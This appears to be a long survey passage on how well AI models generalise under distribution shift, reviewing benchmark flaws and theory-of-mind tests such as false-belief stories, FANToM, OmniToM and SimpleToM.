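Training can give networks high effective robustness and still lower their accuracy on shifted data. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But among networks of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average, because it made the networks less accurate overall. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy on the shifted data. They also found that robustness to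 artificial changes, such as added noise, carried over poorly to natural ones.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together, and on most of their image tests the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For satellite pictures from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The kind of data can matter more. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, scored well above the ImageNet line.

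If social tasks behaved like this, developers could get most of their robustness by raising ordinary test scores. They would also need fewer labels for testing. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on shifted data has a strong linear relationship with their accuracy on ordinary data, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line, so unlabeled shifted data can be enough to estimate shifted accuracy. This cannot work for a pure concept shift, where the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, because the models will agree exactly as often as before.

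Miller and colleagues themselves reported an exception. Among models that were 95% accurate at finding tumors in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases, on the tumor dataset and four of five others, where models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on unfamiliar data.

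When models rely on shortcuts, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data, particularly if some training labels are wrong. In an experiment from *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a network learned to read handwritten digits whose color usually indicated the label. When some labels were wrong and training continued until the network fitted those too, higher accuracy on familiar digits went with lower accuracy on digits whose color was less informative. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do. Labels for social data are often noisy because annotators disagree, so accuracy on familiar social data may be a less dependable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data.

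The regularity may also partly reflect the choice of tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and proves that the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading datasets still show the line, which suggests that they are poor tests for shortcuts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a benchmark, NICO++, whose designers measured covariate and concept shift and found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range.

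Averaging over a whole test can also make accuracy on familiar data appear to rise in line with accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted tests for subsets in which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy on shifted data, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They found coherent subsets, some of which made up more than half of the test. According to a university news article about the work, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that had improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart. Because the method looks for such subsets, it shows how large a hidden failure can be, but not how likely one is in any given group of patients.

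For language models, success on one shifted test is a poor guide to success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used one dataset for training and seven others as shifted tests. At each checkpoint t during training, they predicted the score on shifted test d from the familiar score and kept the remainder,

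e_t(d) = s_t(d) − f_d(s_t(familiar)),

which is much like effective robustness. They then checked whether the remainders for different tests rose and fell together. Some pairs of tests did so in one model and moved in opposite directions in another, with no pattern by size or training data. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another where guessing would give 50%. Both families are small and old by current standards, and the task isn't a social one. Still, there is no reason to assume that a model which copes with paraphrases will also cope with unfamiliar customs.

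### Selective robustness: a worked case

Greiche and colleagues adapted CheckList's pairs to social behavior by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra decide whether to transfer a hospital's emergency supplies to another hospital, whose manager faced the same choice. The payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both transferred, each hospital got 3 points, and if both kept their supplies, each got 1. If only one transferred, it got 0 and the other got 5, so a hospital always scored higher by keeping its supplies, whatever the other did. The payoffs were the same whether the hospitals shared a regional arrangement or had separate local ones, so any difference in behavior between the two cases had to come from the social description.

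The context had five versions. The minimal one gave only the manager's role and the arrangement. Neutral padding added trivia about inventory software, and generic social background added facts such as the manager's two assistants. Descriptive grounding explained that the arrangement's shortage procedure covered this decision. Normative grounding stated that the manager's role required following the procedure. Each version was written in four formats, which were standard prose, bullet points, a table of fields and values, and alternative prose. The two worlds, five versions and four formats gave 40 prompts, and each model received every prompt ten times.

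Let p(w, s) be the average probability of a transfer in world w under surface form s. The two measures are

surface sensitivity = the mean, over both worlds and the three other forms s, of |p(w, s) − p(w, standard)|,

world responsiveness = the mean, over all four forms s, of p(regional, s) − p(local, s).

A selectively robust model has low surface sensitivity and high world responsiveness. For Terra with normative grounding, the transfer probabilities were as follows.

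| World | Standard prose | Bullets | Fields and values | Alternative prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Local | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

In the regional world, the other forms differ from standard prose by 0.03 points on average. In the local world, the three differences are 0.5, 0.7 and 89.0 points, an average of about 30. Surface sensitivity, averaged over both worlds, is therefore about 15 points, while world responsiveness is 99.98 − 22.85, or about 77 points. The surface average hides the one large difference, much as average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. In the local world, two rewordings made almost no difference, but the third nearly reversed the decision, even though it mostly rearranged the sentences, for instance by moving the manager's obligation from the beginning to the end. Greiche and colleagues compare the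 result with an audit by Ye and colleagues, in which format changes shifted cooperation in a similar game by up to 76 points.

The full results, in percentage points, were:

| Context | Sol: surface sensitivity | Sol: world responsiveness | Terra: surface sensitivity | Terra: world responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Neutral padding | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
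| Generic background | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| Descriptive grounding | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| Normative grounding | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

Neutral padding cut Sol's surface sensitivity by more than half, but Sol also almost stopped distinguishing the two worlds. Both measures are necessary because surface sensitivity alone would have made this look like an improvement. Only grounding improved both measures for both models.

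Greiche and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single scenario and a single model family, and had no independent check on the wordings. They add that the grounded prompts repeated the difference between the worlds, so the models may have responded to the repetition rather than to the link with the decision. Other details of the method also call for caution. Sol helped draft the prompts, which might have favored it over Terra. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not describe how they behave when they can reason first. The statistical intervals are narrow (14.2 to 15.8 for Terra's surface sensitivity with normative grounding), but they cover only variation between repeated calls, not variation across paraphrases or dilemmas.

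### How a test can mislead

All these methods depend on sound test items, but popular social tests contain many flawed ones. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) audited three of these tests. SocialIQa has multiple-choice questions about everyday motives and feelings. ToMi generates stories in which people move objects and others may not notice. FauxPas-EAI has 44 short stories, half of which contain a social blunder. Two researchers reviewed every item under a senior colleague's supervision.

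In SocialIQa, 576 of 1,954 questions (29.5%) had flaws. Of these, 361 had unclear or confused meanings, including some so vague that several answers were equally plausible. Another 130 had implausible or socially odd answers, and 85 had structural errors, such as duplicated options. Of 600 ToMi questions, 270 confused the characters' roles, 126 had the wrong story type, and 50 (about 8%) had an official answer that contradicted the story. Four of the FauxPas-EAI stories were faulty.

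Mousavi and colleagues removed the flawed items from SocialIQa and FauxPas-EAI, corrected ToMi and scored five models again. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | SocialIQa | ToMi | FauxPas-EAI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56%, 63% | 47%, 69% | 60%, 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71%, 80% | 67%, 73% | 75%, 75% |
| GPT-4 | 81%, 90% | 70%, 85% | 82%, 84% |
| o1-preview | 80%, 92% | 76%, 86% | 70%, 71% |
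| Llama 3.1 8B | 71%, 79% | 68%, 81% | 61%, 60% |

The models are out of date, but the tests' faults do not depend on which models are used. On SocialIQa, about 280 of o1-preview's roughly 390 apparent errors fell on flawed questions, which put it just behind GPT-4 when it should have been just ahead. Dropping vague questions raises the scores but also removes ambiguity that people deal with every day, so the higher scores do not show that the models are that good at social reasoning in general. Newer tests also have problems, and researchers dispute some items in FANToM, a test of beliefs in conversation.

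Scoring rules also introduce errors. ToMi required an exact match with the official answer, so a model that named the right room lost the point if the official answer was a box in that room. Such mismatches made up about 30% of the responses marked wrong. The corrected ToMi scores allow for this, so the gains in the table come partly from fairer marking. For FauxPas-EAI, the usual method counts the letters by which a response differs from the official answer. GPT-4o, which judged responses by meaning, agreed more closely with human markers than this method did (0.89 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

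How questions are worded and presented can also raise or lower a model's score. Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each sound SocialIQa question five times, and every model's score fluctuated. They take this as evidence that models match familiar phrasing instead of reasoning. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand and some of the rest may have changed the meaning. They also let models see the earlier questions about each ToMi story, as people taking the test would. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 73% to 84% and o1-preview's from 86% to 91%, but the other three models did slightly worse.

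Audits of benchmarks can also miss errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that a material share of those verdicts were wrong. It could find only scores that were too low, because it examined no runs marked as passes.

If a model's training data included test items, its scores can be too high and the test is no longer out-of-distribution. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting such exposure in their models, but the results were mostly unclear. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that models differ substantially in how much their scores respond to cues associated with leaked items, so equal scores may not reflect equal ability.

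Human scores help check how difficult a test is, but only if people and models take the same test. Taori and colleagues could rule out harder pictures as the cause of one drop in model scores because people did about equally well on the original ImageNet test and its replication. The audit of SocialIQa describes o1-preview's 92% as better than human accuracy, but that score covers only the sound questions, while the human figure of 87% covers the full set, including the flawed ones. On the full set, o1-preview scored 80%. If people gave the official answer to 60% of the flawed questions, about the rate inferred from GPT-4's scores, they would have scored about 98% on the sound ones, 6 points ahead of o1-preview.

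## Can models track what people believe when the story changes?

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue and the reader must predict what the character thinks or does. It is well suited to comparing answers to a story and a slightly altered version of it, because changing a few words can reverse the right answer.

In one classic version, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads the label, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. The reader knows about the popcorn and has to keep that knowledge separate from Sam's belief. If the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, so the right answer is that she believes the bag contains popcorn, although the contents, the label and most of the wording are the same.

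Psychologists call this the unexpected-contents or Smarties task. In the unexpected-transfer task, best known as the Sally-Anne test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally should look in the basket when she returns, unless the containers are glass or someone has told her about the move.

A model could pass the standard versions without working out what anyone believes, because the rule "name the label" gives the right answer for every opaque bag. False-belief stories are also common in training data, as *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) points out, so a model may have memorized them or learned a template. The transparent bag tests world responsiveness because naming the label is always wrong there.

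### The dispute of 2023

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave stories like these to several language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, a score comparable to a nine-year-old's, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. The two percentages are hard to compare because the later version included control stories in which the character knows the truth. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the 2024 version's forty tasks from scratch to keep models from recalling them, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Kosinski concluded that either language models now had theory of mind or the standard tests did not measure it.

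The psychologist Tomer Ullman disputed the premise in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered Kosinski's stories and recorded how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the popcorn story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
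| Sam cannot read | No reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

The transfer stories gave similar results. In one, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket.

GPT-3.5's answers could also change with formatting that had no bearing on the story. When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, the transparent bag did make "popcorn" the more likely word, at 58%. But in an earlier draft, Ullman had accidentally typed two spaces before one sentence, which made "chocolate" more likely.

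Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A program that knows 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers, and should not be credited with learning 99% of multiplication. However, long multiplication requires little except multiplying, whereas the altered stories also require knowledge of plastic, labels and reading. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) suggests that models may have failed to infer that people can see inside a transparent container, which would be a gap in their knowledge of objects. It tested this by stating the inference in the story to see how much of the failure the gap explained. This explanation does not cover all of Ullman's cases, since a model does not need to know about plastic to infer that Mark knows where he put the cat.

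### Ten kinds of alteration

Ullman had tried only a few stories on a single model. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, built a larger set by hand. They wrote seven scenarios, altered each in up to ten ways, and attached 16 questions to each resulting story, for 1,088 questions in total. Many are control questions, such as what a container really holds.

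They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX. Each model answered once directly and once after writing down the character's belief sentence by sentence, a form of step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting. The table gives average accuracy across the six.

| Story | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
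| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| A preposition changes, such as "in" to "on" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The character cannot interpret the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The character filled or labeled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The question is about someone else's belief | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
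| The character can judge from past patterns | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| A known trickster gives false information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character must infer from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| All stories | 49.9% | 53.8% |

When the models answered directly, irrelevant details barely affected their accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the change to the story gave the character different evidence. Llama 3 70B was right about every unaltered story but only 42.9% of those with transparent containers. Vicuna was right about 27.3% of unaltered stories and 69.2% of those with transparent containers, as one would expect from a model that tends to name the real contents whatever the character can see.

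Step-by-step prompting helped greatly with the trickster but hurt in four of the ten kinds. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, has less influence as the model adds intermediate steps. Correct steps and correct final answers tended to go together, which suggests that the models usually made their mistakes in the steps rather than ignoring them when answering.

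The samples are much smaller than 1,088 suggests. Individual models' percentages are mostly multiples of 1/14, 1/12, 1/10 or 1/8, which implies that each model's score for each kind of story rests on at most 14 questions. Nickel and colleagues credit a model with limited robustness if it scores above 50% on at least five of the ten kinds, and only Llama 3 70B and DBRX did so. With two possible answers and so few questions, a model that guessed at random would meet that standard about a third of the time.

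Nickel and colleagues did not test people on the stories, some of which are not easy. In one, Esther receives a box of sweets with a note from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. She has told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. The box holds licorice, but Esther should expect truffles. The researchers also left out reasoning models, because they could not control the format of the reasoning. The six models they tested are now old, so the scores show how such models failed but are weak evidence about current ones.

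### Reasoning models and altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested the newer systems GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude, running Claude with its reasoning on and off. All of them solved the Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made mistakes on the harder versions, where the model must work out what one character thinks another believes. They also made no errors on stories about lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and only a few partial ones on sarcasm and double bluffs. Claude did as well on Sally-Anne with its reasoning off, so these classic tests can no longer show what reasoning adds.

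The seven altered stories, with two questions each, were more informative because they follow Ullman's principles but not his wording, which had been public for years. The reasoning models handled most of them. In one story, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that holds toys but has a label for Nike shoes. All four models said he would believe it held toys, although Grok 3 mini lost half a mark on one question.

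Every model scored zero on two of the stories, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the first. In that story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the second, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both, Adu should see the flower on returning to the room. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the suitcase story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

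De Haan and colleagues think these two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. But the shoe-box story also depends on transparency, and the models handled it. One difference is that the shoe-box story states that you can see what is inside, while the aquarium story leaves the reader to infer it. This difference fits the explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* at least as well as it fits De Haan and colleagues' explanation.

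The official answers to these two stories are also open to dispute. In Ullman's version of the second story, the character "looks around the room" on returning. The new version omits that sentence and ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could think the question is about the moment Adu walks in, before he has noticed anything, and answer "on the chest". The zeros are therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than they appear. Ullman did find that GPT-3.5 still failed on transparent containers when the story had the character look around carefully, but that may not be true of GPT-5.

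### Does reasoning add reliability or a new ability?

De Haan and colleagues' best evidence that reasoning only makes models more reliable is Claude's response to a story in which Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. It had what it needed to solve the problem but did not use it the first time.

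The marks fit this account. Turning reasoning on improved Claude's score on six of the 14 questions, each time from half marks to full marks. But those six questions come from only four stories, and Claude was asked the follow-up question "Why?" only with reasoning off. Changing from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, earned half marks, so some of the half marks could be right answers that Claude abandoned. A better test would ask a model each question many times with reasoning off and check whether it ever gives the right answer. De Haan and colleagues recommend this kind of test but did not run it.

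Other scores in the same study may reflect less well on the models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results on a reworded version of ToMi, the generated stories about moved objects. Some questions are about a character who missed the move and has a false belief, and others are about a character with a true belief.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
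| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

The two OpenAI reasoning models almost never missed a false belief, but they were wrong about most of the true ones. o1-preview would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of false beliefs. A tendency to expect characters to be mistaken would produce this pattern, as well as the wrong answer about a transparent bag. On these stories, then, reasoning partly replaced one kind of error with another. However, the original ToMi had many faulty items, some of which may survive in the reworded version, and all four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

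### Who knows what in a conversation

Short stories state plainly who saw what. In conversation, people come and go, and a listener has to remember who was there when. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, built a test from 256 such conversations. In one, Kailey steps out for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question about that one fact:

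- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model either picks from two options or answers freely.
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? The model lists everyone who does, and separately answers yes or no for each person.
- Given that the dog is a golden retriever, who knows this? Again the model gives a list and then answers yes or no for each person.

All of these depend on who was present when Linda spoke. Kim and colleagues therefore added a strict measure that gives a model credit only if it answers every question about a given fact correctly, excluding free-form answers. A model gets no credit if it says Kailey doesn't know the breed but lists her among the people who do. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 73.3% on the two-option belief questions. On the strict measure, it scored 12.3%, or 26.6% when prompted to think step by step, while people scored 87.5%.

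In 2026, Lukas Frei repeated the test with newer models on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the strict measure, at 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. This is a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain because Frei used a language model to mark the answers, while the original used pattern matching and similarity measures. The test has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it.

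The comparison with people is also rough. Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets, one student per set, so their score of 87.5% means they got 28 sets right. With so few sets, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. People probably still do better than models, but the gap could be well under 20 points.

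The newer models did much better when choosing between stated options than when listing everyone who knew something. People scored almost the same in each format, between 90.6% and 93.8%. Frei infers that people answer every question from one stable picture of the conversation, while models depend more on how the question is asked. But part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a list earns credit only if it includes everyone who knows and nobody who doesn't. If a model judged each person correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would judge all four people in a group correctly only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

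The models sometimes overestimated what people knew and sometimes underestimated it. Claude Opus 4.8 credited a man named Nathaniel with knowing a story that another speaker had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 was sometimes too cautious, leaving people who were present and listening off a list because the conversation never explicitly confirmed that they had taken something in.

Some official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina was absent when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena, and this is arguably the better reading. In a later discussion, Frei accepted that the two answers rest on different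 but possibly equally valid interpretations of who the characters are, and suggested that tests should also assess the reasoning behind an answer. Nobody has counted how many such items there are, so the scores cannot be corrected for them.

Stronger models have appeared since. In LUDIUS, Claude Fable 5.2 tracked beliefs almost as reliably as it recalled past information. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, still describes leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the tests change slightly.

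### Mapping everyone's beliefs

A model can answer one question about a story correctly and still be wrong about other things the characters believe. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box. But Bob should also believe that Alice thinks the ball is in the box. The model may get that wrong, and the error will go unnoticed if no question tests for it.

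Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models write out every relevant belief of every character in 895 short stories, about 25 statements per story. They scored each list by precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, and recall R, the share of the reference list that the model covers. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference list has 25 statements and a model gives 20, 15 of which each match a different reference statement, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 61.6%. Models recovered the plain facts of a story more reliably than they recovered what each character believed about them.

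In a second task, models received the beliefs and had to label them. They were weakest at labeling whether information was private, shared or public, with accuracies between 56% and 75%. Beliefs about other people's beliefs were slightly easier to label than beliefs about the world, so deeper nesting was not the main difficulty.

Models that wrote out beliefs well did not necessarily answer questions well. Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out beliefs but last of nine models on ordinary questions about the same stories, with 54.0%. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in their absence. In *MovieGraph-ToM*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) report a similar split for long film narratives. Models often could not coherently explain answers they had picked correctly,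 and their accuracy dropped sharply when the wrong options were more plausible.

The absolute scores in OmniToM deserve little weight because language models did most of the marking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 decided which statements matched. On 21 stories that people had annotated, Claude's lists scored only 72.9% against the human ones, so even a very good list might fall well short of 100%. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The ranking of the models barely changed, though, and the cases where a model answered correctly but got the beliefs wrong don't depend on the exact scores.

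### Matching behavior or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" it. On one meaning, a model has theory of mind if it infers the same mental states from someone's actions as a person would. On the other, it must also reach them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's results bear on the first meaning, and Ullman tried to test the second with his alterations.

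A language model can give the same answers as a person without computing them the same way. Some animals touch their own forehead when they see a red mark on it in a mirror, and researchers take this as a sign that they recognize themselves. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but this would not be evidence that it recognizes itself or a reason to discredit the test for animals. For the same reason, Kosinski's dilemma leaves out a third option, that false-belief tasks work for children but not for language models.

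Hu and colleagues describe two ways a model can score well for the wrong reasons. It may predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens, or its developers may have trained it on the items that earlier versions failed. The researchers call the second "training away" and recommend testing open models that stay fixed. The FANToM results illustrate the problem with models that can change. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on the strict measure in June 2023 and 4.1% in October, under the same version name.

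A model can also fail on an altered story for reasons other than an inability to track beliefs. Altered stories are longer and stranger, and they draw on knowledge of materials and space. In a written story, a narrator who mentions a label also implies that it matters. In a 2024 experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, people also did worse on altered stories, although they still did much better than the models. This result casts some doubt on Ullman's earlier assumption that the alterations were trivial, and it makes the lack of human scores in Nickel and colleagues' study a serious gap.

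Hu and colleagues think scientists should focus on how a model computes its answers. They accept a stricter standard for products that could cause emotional or physical harm, where a model may need to answer correctly however complicated the situation is. For robustness, behavior matters first, because a wrong answer is no more useful to a user if the model misunderstood plastic rather than people. But no test can cover every story, so evidence about how a model reaches its answers helps predict how it will handle new ones. Predicting beliefs is also only part of the skill. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), when the task was to act in a way that brought about a belief, GPT-5 outscored people, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below them.

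Researchers have begun to examine models' internal computation directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify both what the main character believed and what was true, so the models represented the two separately. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

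The separation may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* concludes that models assemble their answers from general-purpose parts, including a mechanism that detects when a representation diverges from reality. An outdated map or photograph diverges from reality just as a false belief does. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs or maps, although some researchers dispute how specific it is. A general mechanism could well cope with unfamiliar stories better than a memorized template. But it would still give the wrong answer about the transparent bag if nothing else in the model represented the fact that Sam could see the popcorn.

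## Can models act on what they infer about other people?

A correct belief about someone is useful only if it affects what one does next. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Tests designed for people mostly measure prediction. Psychologists can usually assume that someone who expects an opponent to play Rock will use that expectation when choosing a move, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model.

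### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Their evidence comes from Rock, Paper, Scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time, and a separate prompt asked it to predict the opponent's next move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured play by regret, the reward that a player gives up by not making the best reply. Over T rounds,

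regret per round = (1/T) Σ_t [r_best(t) − r(t)],

where r(t) is the player's reward in round t and r_best(t) is the reward from the best reply. A player who always answers Rock with Paper has a regret of 0. One who chooses all three moves equally often wins, ties and loses equally often, and has a regret of 1.

They also calculated what the regret would have been if the model had always made the best reply to its own prediction. A wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which adds 1.5 points of regret on average if the two are equally common. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of moves correctly, so its regret would have been only 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, almost as bad as choosing at random.

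| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Choosing each move equally often is the game's well-known equilibrium strategy. No opponent can exploit it, so it is a sensible way to play a stranger, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent who has played Rock fifty times in a row. The models may have learned it as the standard advice for this game.

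The same approach can measure how much a task requires adaptation, by calculating the regret when the best reply to one partner is used with another. With opponents who each repeat a single move, this regret averages 1 point per round, the same as for random play. In a task where one way of behaving suits every partner, it is 0, and a high score would not be evidence of adaptation.

All these models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the distinction between inferring and acting is still relevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it the knowing–doing gap and treats it as a deeper problem for theory-of-mind tests than leaked test items.

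### Moldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in everyday stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about the story:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

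In one story, Mary is about to buy a can with mold inside. She cannot see the mold, so she does not know about it, will pay for the can, and is acting reasonably when she does. The stories never mention what anyone sees or thinks, so the reader must infer it. Language models wrote 3,600 stories covering ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand sales and locked phones, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound.

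The table gives accuracy for some of the smaller and older models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |

Stronger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30% lower on behavior. Only o1-preview exceeded 80% on behavior, scoring 84.1%. Scores for judgment were generally even lower. Because o1-preview is a reasoning model, it can write down that Mary is unaware of the mold and use this in the next step. But GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and still scored much lower on behavior than on awareness, so reasoning does not guarantee that a model will use what the character knows.

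Qwen2.5-14B scored 15.5% on a two-way question, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have consistently judged Mary's purchase as though she could see the mold. The much weaker Llama 3.2 3B did better just by scoring at chance. Some of these errors could instead come from the ambiguity of "reasonable", which can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts. Buying moldy chips is not sensible given the facts. The behavior question doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence of a gap.

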